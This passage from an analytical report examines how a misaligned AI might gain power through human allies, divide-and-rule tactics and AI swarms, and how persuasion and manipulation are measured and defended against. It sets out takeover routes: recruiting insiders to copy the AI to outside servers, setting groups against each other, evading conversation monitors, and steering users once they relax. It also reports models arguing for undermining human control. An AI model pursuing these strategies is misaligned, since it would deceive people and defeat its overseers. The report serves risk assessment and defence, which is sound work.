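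Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. The fourth step of his argument, that the most intelligent will gain power, is the weakest, since the most powerful people today are seldom the most intelligent, and laws and armies help them keep their power. Even if all four steps are right, they give nobody a reason to help a particular AI. Patel accepted them but objected that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change he was agreeing to. Sutton himself said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which rules out a hostile takeover.

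The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to create a "worthy successor". According to a report shared by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life. He has held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a former congressman, Brad Carson, disagreeing at one such event and saying that AI could remain "just a tool for us".

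An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues for deliberately handing power to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. It claims that such AIs would probably be more virtuous than people, make better decisions, and cope better with very fast AI progress. The proposal concerns which AIs to build and trust, so a system that took power by deceiving its developers would be a poor candidate.

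All of these people attach conditions to the transfer of power. A misaligned AI could falsely claim to meet those conditions, but successionists who believed it might turn against it when they learned the truth. Successionists also have an unusually strong reason to demand proof, because they think the wrong successor could ruin the whole future. However, as with AI advisers, a good record would not prove that an AI meets the conditions.

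Nobody knows how many people hold such views. In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis described asking audiences at his talks whether humanity should build godlike machines even though they might wipe us out. Usually 40% to 60% said yes. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so they may be very different from the general public. People could also say yes without welcoming extinction, and de Garis called himself "highly ambivalent".

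### People who think AI is owed rights

Someone could want to free an AI without wanting it to take power. Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* A person who believed this about an existing system might see copying it to an outside server as a rescue. The users who saved their chatbots' personalities in files had a similar motive, though they broke no security rules.

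But many measures that would protect an AI's welfare don't require giving up control of it. A company could store an old model instead of deleting it, or allow a model to end abusive conversations, and still keep the model on a secure server. Granting these protections might remove some people's reason to help an AI escape.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reported that in 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Someone could hold both views if they opposed creating beings that people would then mistreat. Only about one in five thought that any existing AI was sentient, so many supporters of rights presumably had future systems in mind. The answers don't show how many people would break a rule for an AI, let alone help one take over.

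### Gain, resentment and the winning side

An ally who wants money has no particular loyalty to the AI, so a larger reward from the developer might persuade them to report it. A bribe would do little to sway someone like Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba without pay. An ally who wants money would also be wise to demand payment in advance, because nobody could make the AI keep its promises after a takeover.

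Some people might help a misaligned AI because they hate the present order and want it to fall. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux found that people with a strong wish for disruption were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, whichever side the rumours hurt. Sharing a rumour takes seconds and is usually legal, so this is weak evidence that they would take serious risks for an AI. Wanting change is also much milder than wanting destruction. Sutton, for example, told Patel that he was open to change because the current situation was "pretty bad", but he wanted a good outcome.

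Others might dislike the AI but join because they expect it to win. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 1 unit to an engineer, and that having helped a losing AI would cost him 9, because he would go to prison. If p is the chance that the AI wins, he gains by joining only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9,

which means that p must be above 90%. If he could pass off his help as ordinary work and so reduce the expected cost to 1, he would join at anything above 50%. A misaligned AI would therefore want to look unstoppable while asking for favours that people could later explain away. It could quote sincere claims that succession is inevitable, such as Sutton's. But allies of this kind would desert it as soon as it seemed to be losing.

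### A thousand sympathisers or one insider

Suppose an AI needs someone to copy it to an outside server, and 50 employees have the necessary access. If 1,000 sympathisers were scattered at random among 100 million adults, the expected number among those 50 employees would be 0.0005, so almost certainly none of them would be a sympathiser.

Sympathy is probably more common inside the AI industry. *Why I am not a successionist* reports an impression, not a count, that a large fraction of people in AI safety would accept the replacement of humanity by a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI. Being well-aligned is an important condition. But if 1 in 50 employees sympathised with the AI in question, a random group of 50 would have a 64% chance of including at least one sympathiser (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

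Sympathising is much easier than committing a crime. If only 1 in 20 sympathisers would copy the AI, the chance that any of the 50 employees would do it falls to about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The AI would also have to find that person without alerting the other 49. The AI's chance of being copied depends far more on how many insiders would act than on how many outsiders approve.

Successionist ideas may have reached people with a lot of authority. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* relays the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a 2015 party that digital life was a "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Even if the recollection is accurate, a philosophical remark is no evidence that Page would help an AI defy its developers.

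Sympathisers outside the company would matter more once an AI had escaped. They could rent servers, pay its bills and host spare copies, which would make it harder to shut down. They could also help beforehand by opposing safety rules, but most people who oppose such rules have reasons other than helping an AI. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) argues against fear-based centralised control of AI and for decentralised cooperation. Making that argument does not make someone an ally of a misaligned AI, even though such an AI might benefit if governments took the advice.

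### How divide-and-rule works

Divide-and-rule is a strategy for keeping potential opponents from uniting, often by offering some of them better treatment than the rest. In *Divide and Conquer* (2010), Posner, Spier and Vermeule treated it as a family of tactics, with examples from labour law, antitrust law and imperialism.

Polarisation can happen without any such strategy. De Garis predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them, and that the two would fight a war late this century that killed billions. He estimated the death toll by extending a graph of deaths in past wars, which is a very unreliable method. In his account, people start the quarrel themselves, over whether to build the machines at all. An AI might benefit from such a split, but it would be practising divide-and-rule only if it worked to create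 the split or keep it going.

Barry Weingast modelled the problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) as a game in which two groups of citizens can stop a ruler's abuses only by acting together. An AI can take the ruler's place in the same game. The AI attacks group A, which loses 3 units unless both groups resist. Any group that resists loses 1 unit, whether or not the resistance succeeds.

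| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses nothing |
| A gives in | A loses 3, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses nothing |

If the game is played only once, B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A can work this out, so it gives in and loses 3 units instead of resisting alone and losing 4. The attack succeeds even though the two groups would have lost only 2 units in total by resisting together.

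Joint resistance saves A 2 units, so A could offer B up to 2 for its help, which would more than cover B's cost of 1. But if the AI keeps the 3 units it takes from A, it can pay B slightly more than 1 to stay out and still have almost 2 left. B will prefer that to A's best offer, which leaves B with only 1 after its cost. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) used this kind of reasoning in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* to explain how rulers who plundered their countries stayed in power. A ruler could defeat a challenge from one group by taxing it and using the money to bribe another. If every group expected this, none would challenge him, and he would seldom have to pay the bribe.

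B's calculation changes if it expects the AI to attack it next. Suppose that B would lose 3 units in a later attack, because A could not help once it had fallen, and that successful joint resistance would end the threat for good. If B thinks the later attack has probability q, it expects to lose 3q on average by staying out and 1 by resisting alongside A. B should therefore resist if q is above one-third. If the later attack is so distant that B gives it half as much weight, q has to be above two-thirds.

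Fear of being next is still not enough, because resisting is worthwhile only if the other group resists too. If each group expects the other to give in, both will give in. Weingast argued that a constitution can solve this problem by specifying in advance which abuses everyone should resist together. An AI trying to prevent joint resistance could reassure B that it was safe, delay its attack on B, or convince each group that the other would give in. It could also make the attack on A so ambiguous that people disagreed about whether it had happened.

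In this model, the AI can already take things from some people and use them to reward others. A chatbot on its developer's server can do little of either. At that stage it would have to rely on information, for example by giving each group a reason to doubt the other.

### Where opposition might split

Rival states are the most obvious example. If one country pauses its most advanced AI after a dangerous incident, the other may overtake it. De Garis thought that neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent military robots. An AI that advised officials in both countries could tell each side that the other would cheat on an agreement to pause. It might not have to lie, since some of the evidence for cheating could be real.

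Companies have conflicting incentives when exposing a misaligned AI would mean publicising a competitor's dangerous model. A company gains customers by doing so, but it may keep quiet if the likely response is a rule that also restricts its own products. Under Moravec's plan for rogue robot companies, each company's software would oblige it to withhold services from the rogue, so none could leave the expense to the others.

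Business owners might tolerate an AI that raised their profits through automation, leaving the workers who lost their jobs to oppose it alone. Moravec proposed taxing robot industries to give everyone a pension, eventually from birth. That would reduce the conflict, but it would also give both groups a reason to keep the machines running.

People who believe that AI is conscious may see a shutdown as killing, while doubters may see it as maintenance. Sutton told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. An AI could tell believers that it was afraid and doubters that it was only a tool, but it would risk exposure if the two groups compared their conversations. Using chatbots can also change whether people believe AI is conscious, as the four-week trial of friendly chatbots showed, so the division could grow without an AI planning it.

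Rivalries between states, between companies, and between workers and owners are old and well documented, but the idea that an AI would exploit them for its own ends is conjecture. Researchers could test part of it by having people play the two-group game with an AI adviser that talks privately to each side and has the hidden goal of making the attack succeed.

### AI swarms

An AI that wanted to divide large groups would need to speak through many accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, can work across several platforms, and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts could often be identified because they posted the same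 text at the same time. A swarm could avoid this by giving each account its own style and schedule.

Schroeder and colleagues describe two opposite uses of a swarm. It could make an opinion look popular everywhere by having apparently independent people express it in many communities. It could also tell each community a different story, tailored to that community's language and grievances, so that the groups found it harder to agree on anything. Only the second is divide-and-rule, though the first could help an AI by making its critics think they were alone. A swarm could also harass particular critics until they withdrew from public life, without having to change anyone's opinion.

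There is some evidence that the technology works. Language models can write convincing posts cheaply, and the article mentions AI-generated fakes in several 2024 election campaigns. Claims that swarms would change a society's beliefs are projections, and Schroeder and colleagues say the outcome depends on how platforms are designed and governed.

The best test so far of a large covert campaign gives reason to doubt that such campaigns work. During the 2016 American election, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and no meaningful link between seeing the posts and becoming more polarised. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran the campaign by hand, which limited how much it could post and how fast it could learn.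 That is true, but an AI swarm would still have to reach people outside the small group who already saw most of the posts.

The article is mainly about swarms that people control. It comes closest to discussing misalignment when it suggests that large groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon the limits their designers set. If that happened, the agents might have different goals, and an AI that relied on thousands of them to divide its opponents could face divisions among them.

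Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators might welcome exposure, since news of a fake campaign makes people distrust one another. A foreign state could benefit from this distrust even after people knew it was responsible. A misaligned AI would have much more to lose, because news that an AI was setting people against one another would give each group a reason to think the AI might target it next.

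## Measuring persuasion and manipulation for risk assessment

Before releasing a model, an AI developer wants to know how much damage it could do by influencing people. Three quantities are relevant, but most tests measure only one or two. Capability is what the model can achieve when someone pushes it to persuade. Willingness, also called propensity, is how often it tries. Harm is the damage that results once people use it.

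Suppose two models each have 100 million conversations. The first could talk 1 user in 100 into a harmful act but tries in only one conversation in a million, so it makes 100 attempts and succeeds about once. The second could persuade only 1 user in 10,000 but tries in every conversation, so it succeeds about 10,000 times. A capability test would rank the first model as more dangerous. The first model could in fact be more dangerous if the one person it persuaded was an engineer who could copy it to an outside server.

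### Testing whether a model will try

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which counts a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they would work. The researchers tell the model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and a third judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of mass murder, and researchers could not ethically test the latter on people.

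GPT-4o argued for 59 of 100 clearly harmful acts but refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts. Its safeguards against assisting a crime evidently did not extend to persuading someone else to commit one. Another 100 statements concerned undermining human control, such as telling the user to give the AI full access to a computer system. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for such statements.

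Developers can reduce this willingness. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), the same team reports that it told Google about its results and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. But retraining GPT-4o to ignore its safeguards almost eliminated its refusals.

The model that judged the messages agreed with human raters 84% of the time on a sample that included many difficult cases. It was much worse at grading how forceful an attempt to persuade was, so the test records only whether a message contained one.

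A bigger limitation is that the test measures whether an AI obeys requests. An AI with a hidden aim could refuse all of these requests, because refusing would make it look safe without setting back that aim. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that quietly built a user's trust would need a different kind of test.

Akbulut and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring what a model does unprompted. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in every conversation. They told it to use manipulative tactics in half of the experiment's AI conditions and not to deceive anyone in the other half. Another model searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had not.

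The extra manipulation usually made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they are a reason not to measure how well a model manipulates by counting its manipulative tactics.

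Capability also varies with the setting. Gemini had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on health, and results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model's rank on one manipulation task did not carry over to others. In that study, the highest rates of manipulation required prompts that explicitly permitted it, which ordinary products seldom include. A single score therefore can't represent how manipulative a model is in general.

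### Games between models and simulated people

Trials with people are slow, and the model being tested may change before they finish. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the company ran its two human persuasion tests on a near-final version of the model and judged that the results still applied to the launched version. Using models in place of the human participants makes testing much faster.

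OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes two games of this kind. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a particular word. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. The released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations but collected only 4% of the money, or about $15 per payment. These results are hard to apply to fraud against people, because GPT-4o had no real money to lose.

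A model's refusals can also hide its capability. OpenAI left the released o1 out of a comparison of political messages because it refused to write them. An earlier version that lacked the safeguards wrote them, and raters found its messages about as persuasive as GPT-4o's. A capability test should use a version without the safeguards, because a misaligned AI might refuse when a user asks for propaganda and still write it for its own purposes.

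Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides the best check on whether simulated people respond like real ones. The lab had models try to reverse the opinions of 8,913 people on nine topics, such as nuclear power and gene editing. It then repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini playing the people. The table gives the success rates for five of the nine models tested on both real and simulated people.

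| Model doing the persuading | Success with people | Success with simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

On average, models succeeded with 76% of the simulated people and 51% of the real ones. Researchers couldn't correct for this by scaling the numbers down, because the simulation didn't exaggerate every model's success equally. GPT-4o was the second most persuasive of the nine models with simulated people and the second least persuasive with real ones. The lab points out that the overall trends were similar, and the rank correlation of about 0.5 across the nine models supports this. That might be good enough for choosing which models to test on people, but a developer that relied on the simulation alone could badly misjudge a particular model.

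The human figures have problems too. The lab counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, even one point on a ten-point scale, and it describes no control group. Someone who carelessly picks an extreme number will tend to give a more moderate one the second time, and because the models always argued against a person's first answer, the lab would have counted that change as persuasion.

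Simulation can also change how the persuader behaves. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

### Two scores for GPT-4o

Another method is to have people rate written arguments. OpenAI based its version on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models reply to the posts, and asked human raters to score the human and model replies from 1 to 5. A model's percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from it scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply.

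Linch puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in this test, although OpenAI reports a range of roughly the 80th to 90th percentile for GPT-4o and three other models. Linch contrasts this with a covert trial in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies on the forum itself. Linch says GPT-4o's success at changing minds there put it at the 98th percentile.

The two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's raters judged arguments about opinions they might never have held, whereas on Reddit the person who held the opinion decided whether it had changed. OpenAI also compared AI replies with human replies it had picked because they were already persuasive. The Reddit figure compares the AI with the forum's users, many of whom may rarely change anyone's mind. If most users succeed with 1 reply in 100, an account that succeeds with only 1 in 10 could outrank nearly all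 of them.

The AI accounts also used false identities, such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People may have been persuaded by the claimed experience rather than the argument. Linch puts the gap between the scores at more than a standard deviation. Laboratory tests may well understate what models can do, but the difference between these percentiles can't show that they do.

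The trial was unethical because the forum's users had not agreed to take part and so could not refuse or withdraw. They thought they were discussing their opinions with real people, some of whom had been through terrible experiences. A user who had actually been raped might have replied with her own story. The deception also gave everyone on the forum a reason to doubt the next such story, even if it was true. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash. Linch rightly argues that the trial's dishonesty made it more realistic, since an AI trying to seize power would also lie, but this doesn't justify experimenting on people without their consent.

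### How developers and regulators treat the risk

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for. In December 2024 it rated o1 a "medium" risk for persuasion because the model's arguments were about as persuasive as human writing but not more persuasive than the best human writing.

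OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it the big change he was "definitely not okay with".

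OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. The best argument for removing persuasion is probably that it tends to be slow and reversible. In the experiments described earlier, most effects faded within months, and corrections worked well when people received them immediately. The available tests also give such different results that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

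This reasoning suits election propaganda better than a misaligned AI. If an AI persuades an engineer to copy it to an outside server, nobody may be able to undo the result. OpenAI's alternative measures also don't fully cover this risk. Restrictions on campaigning apply to customers, and a misaligned AI might not follow its developer's rules. Investigators usually find misuse after release, whereas OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release once a model reaches the "high" level of a tracked risk. The tests are unreliable, but that is a better reason to improve them than to stop tracking the risk.

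Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The study by Akbulut and colleagues explains the methods behind the manipulation results the company published with Gemini 3 Pro. Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. For persuasion, it put most of them in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. Its update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tested ten newer models and proposed training models to resist persuasion. Such training could protect AI agents from one another but would do little to protect people.

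The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code defines it mainly by its outcomes. But developers have to assess a model before release, when no outcomes exist yet and it would be wrong to cause serious ones on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure manipulative tactics as well, though they found that these tactics poorly predict whether manipulation succeeds.

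### What a test relevant to takeover would need

A misaligned AI would gain almost nothing by getting strangers to each give up part of a £3 bonus. To find out whether it could gain power through people, researchers would have to let it choose whom to approach, stay in touch with them for months, and ask them for something that would put them at real risk. They would also have to see whether it did any of this without being told to and without realising it was being tested.

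No published experiment comes close to testing whether people will agree to a large request from a chatbot after a long relationship with it. The romance-baiting study lasted only a week and asked little of its volunteers, and the chatbots in the four-week trial made no requests. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need testing.

Average effects would also be the wrong measure, because the AI might need only one helper. If 300 employees took part in such a test and all refused, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar employees would agree (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a company of 5,000 people could still have nearly 50 who would agree, and an AI that chose its targets well would do better than one that approached people at random.

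Researchers cannot ethically run the most informative versions of the test. Akbulut and colleagues used invented charities and food supplements so that nobody could come to real harm, then explained the deception and checked that participants had understood. These precautions are enough for a short study, but they would not be enough for someone who had confided in a false friend for six months, or who had broken a real security rule and could lose their job. Researchers also have most reason to protect the people an AI would find easiest to exploit, such as those who are lonely or in debt.

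An AI company could run a milder test on its own staff, similar to the fake phishing emails that many companies send their employees. Volunteers would agree that an AI colleague might try to get them to break a rule at some point in the next year. The rule would protect only a dummy file, and nobody would be punished for copying it. Knowing about the test would probably make volunteers more careful than usual, so it would be a clear warning if the AI often succeeded, but only mildly reassuring if it rarely did.

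## Defences for individuals and societies

Most defences that researchers have tested protect people from a company or campaign that uses AI to persuade them. A misaligned AI is harder to defend against because it may not cooperate with its own safeguards. The table sorts defences by where they act.

| Where it acts | Example | What it mainly hinders | If the model is the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
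| The model | Training it not to flatter users | Devotion and delusional spirals that nobody planned | Unreliable, since the model may behave well only while that suits its aim |
| The conversation | A separate program that alerts the user | Covert steering | Can work if the program is independent and recognises the manipulation |
| The person | A warning before a chat | Open persuasion | Can work in part, since it doesn't need the model's help |
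| The institution | Two people must approve a risky act | Recruitment of insiders and capture of officials | Can work if the people don't all rely on the same AI |

### Changing the model

The easiest defence is to instruct the model to argue accurately, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Honest users lose little, since the model still debunked conspiracy theories about as well as it did without the instruction, but a model with a hidden aim could ignore it.

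Developers can also train a model not to give in to its users, which might prevent some delusional spirals but could make the model stubborn. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four small, freely available models factual questions, then either disputed a correct answer without giving a reason or supplied evidence against a wrong one. Before any extra training, the models abandoned correct answers between 17% and 74% of the time when challenged without a reason, depending on the model.

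Training models to resist pressure worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less willing to accept real evidence on at least one of two measures. In the worst case, a Llama model's rate of giving in to pressure fell by 33 points, but its rate of accepting evidence fell by about 50. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations.

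This tradeoff may be avoidable. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite cut sycophancy to near zero in six models, without making them ignore evidence.

A company that trains its AI to flatter users less, or to distort less how they come across in writing, may also lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, but they were less willing to accept the text when the AI had been trained to reduce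 these distortions.

None of this removes an AI's hidden aim. Training away flattery could even help a patient, dishonest AI, because an adviser that sometimes disagrees with its user may seem more trustworthy.

Ordinary software outside the model can enforce limits on the length and speed of a chatbot's replies, whatever the model's goals. But in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was still as persuasive as coached debaters under such limits, and a chatbot that takes a minute and a half to write 50 words would frustrate someone who wants help with a long contract.

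### Watching the conversation

A second program can check a chatbot's replies for manipulation during a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points the chatbot followed scripted instructions to manipulate them, for example by warmly praising the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels or claiming to remember the smell of bread. A separate language model checked every reply, and when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog on the screen barked and showed a warning.

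Without protection, people went along with the manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time. With warnings they could dismiss, the figure was 53.7%. When they had to write a response to each warning before continuing, it was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from having no protection. Briefing people about manipulation tactics beforehand didn't clearly help either. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

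The successful warnings did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation themselves. Across all groups, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message, although a button to do so was always available. This suggests that a defence can change what people do without first making them good at detecting manipulation.

A misaligned AI would be harder to catch than a chatbot following a script of five known tricks. It could learn which phrasings trigger a warning, and a monitor that sees only the conversation can't easily tell when a calm, accurate recommendation leaves something out. The monitor must also come from a different source, since a copy of the misaligned AI might share its aims. Users lose some privacy because the monitor reads everything they write. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a freely available model partly so that a future version could run on the user's own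 computer.

Users can also ask for information in a form that is harder to slant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. A table makes it easier to see when the model gives less information about one product than another. But the model still fills in the table, so this defends better against one-sided praise than against false entries.

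### Labels and warnings

Labelling a message as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference, although most people believed the labels they saw.

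Older results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people's opinions of an argument do not reliably predict whether it changes their minds.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do works much better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group got no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its goal.

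Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the instructions. People given the instructions also argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

The label failed because it gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking with an AI. Knowing that a speaker is an AI also gives little clue about whose interests it serves, whereas the instructions supplied that information.

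Nobody could warn people of a misaligned AI's specific aim if its developers didn't know it, so a general warning is more useful. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a model that was trying to change their views. They first told some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. This warning reduced the change in views by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would take had no detectable extra benefit.

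The estimate of one-half is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points on average, while people without a warning moved by about 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only a quarter. But the two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a proper estimate either. As in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, some of the shift may just reflect people giving less extreme answers the second time they were asked, in which case the warning blocked a larger share of the real persuasion. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in September 2026.

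Warnings have failed in other settings. The labels and notice in the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues had no clear effect. In the second experiment on biased writing assistants described earlier (1,097 participants), researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the change in participants' attitudes, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

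One possible reason is that people in a debate can answer the AI, while a writer who has accepted its suggestion would have to argue against her own essay. This can't be the full explanation, because in the first writing experiment, attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

The successful warnings also came just before a single conversation. Someone who opens an assistant every morning would see the same warning hundreds of times and probably stop reading it. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also couldn't see what its users had read. An AI that could see the warning could first agree with it and offer a balanced answer, then start to steer the user once they had relaxed.

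### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, according to the wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban therefore applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters for misalignment because a developer could otherwise say that it never wanted its model to deceive people.

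The ban is still narrow. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that it applies only when several conditions all hold. One concerns significant harm, and an assistant that nudged a million people towards slightly worse software might not cause any of them such harm. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which is when a misaligned AI might first try to manipulate its developer's staff.

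Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this will barely reduce the persuasiveness of an openly artificial chatbot. It could matter more where people would otherwise think they were dealing with a human, as in a romance fraud or a job advert from an AI posing as a human client. But an AI running such a scheme would presumably break the rule. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest learning from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors. They add that authorities would need to be able to audit what a company reports about its chatbot's purpose.

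Laws on companion chatbots deal with attachment and dependence. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

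China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five government agencies issued them in response to risks that include emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Providers must give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply. As of early October, the rules were too new for anyone to judge whether they reduce dependence.

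The Chinese rules cover services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship. They exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools, according to Just Security, so they do little about covert steering by an assistant that never pretends to be a friend. None of these laws can deter an AI directly, but they can give its developer a financial reason to look for manipulation.

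### The cost of general distrust

Warning people to distrust an AI can make them reject true claims, which is as much a mistake as accepting false ones. Suppose an assistant tells a user 100 things she didn't know, 95 of them true, and she believes 80% of each kind. She gains 76 true beliefs and 4 false ones. If a warning makes her half as likely to believe anything the assistant tells her, she gains 38 fewer true beliefs and 2 fewer false ones. That could be a good trade if one of the false beliefs would have led her to copy a dangerous AI to an outside server, but it is a very bad one for someone asking about vaccines.

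It is unclear whether real warnings have this effect. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in AI generally, which is encouraging. But they didn't test whether the warning also made people resist an AI that was correcting a false belief, and they suggest that future research should.

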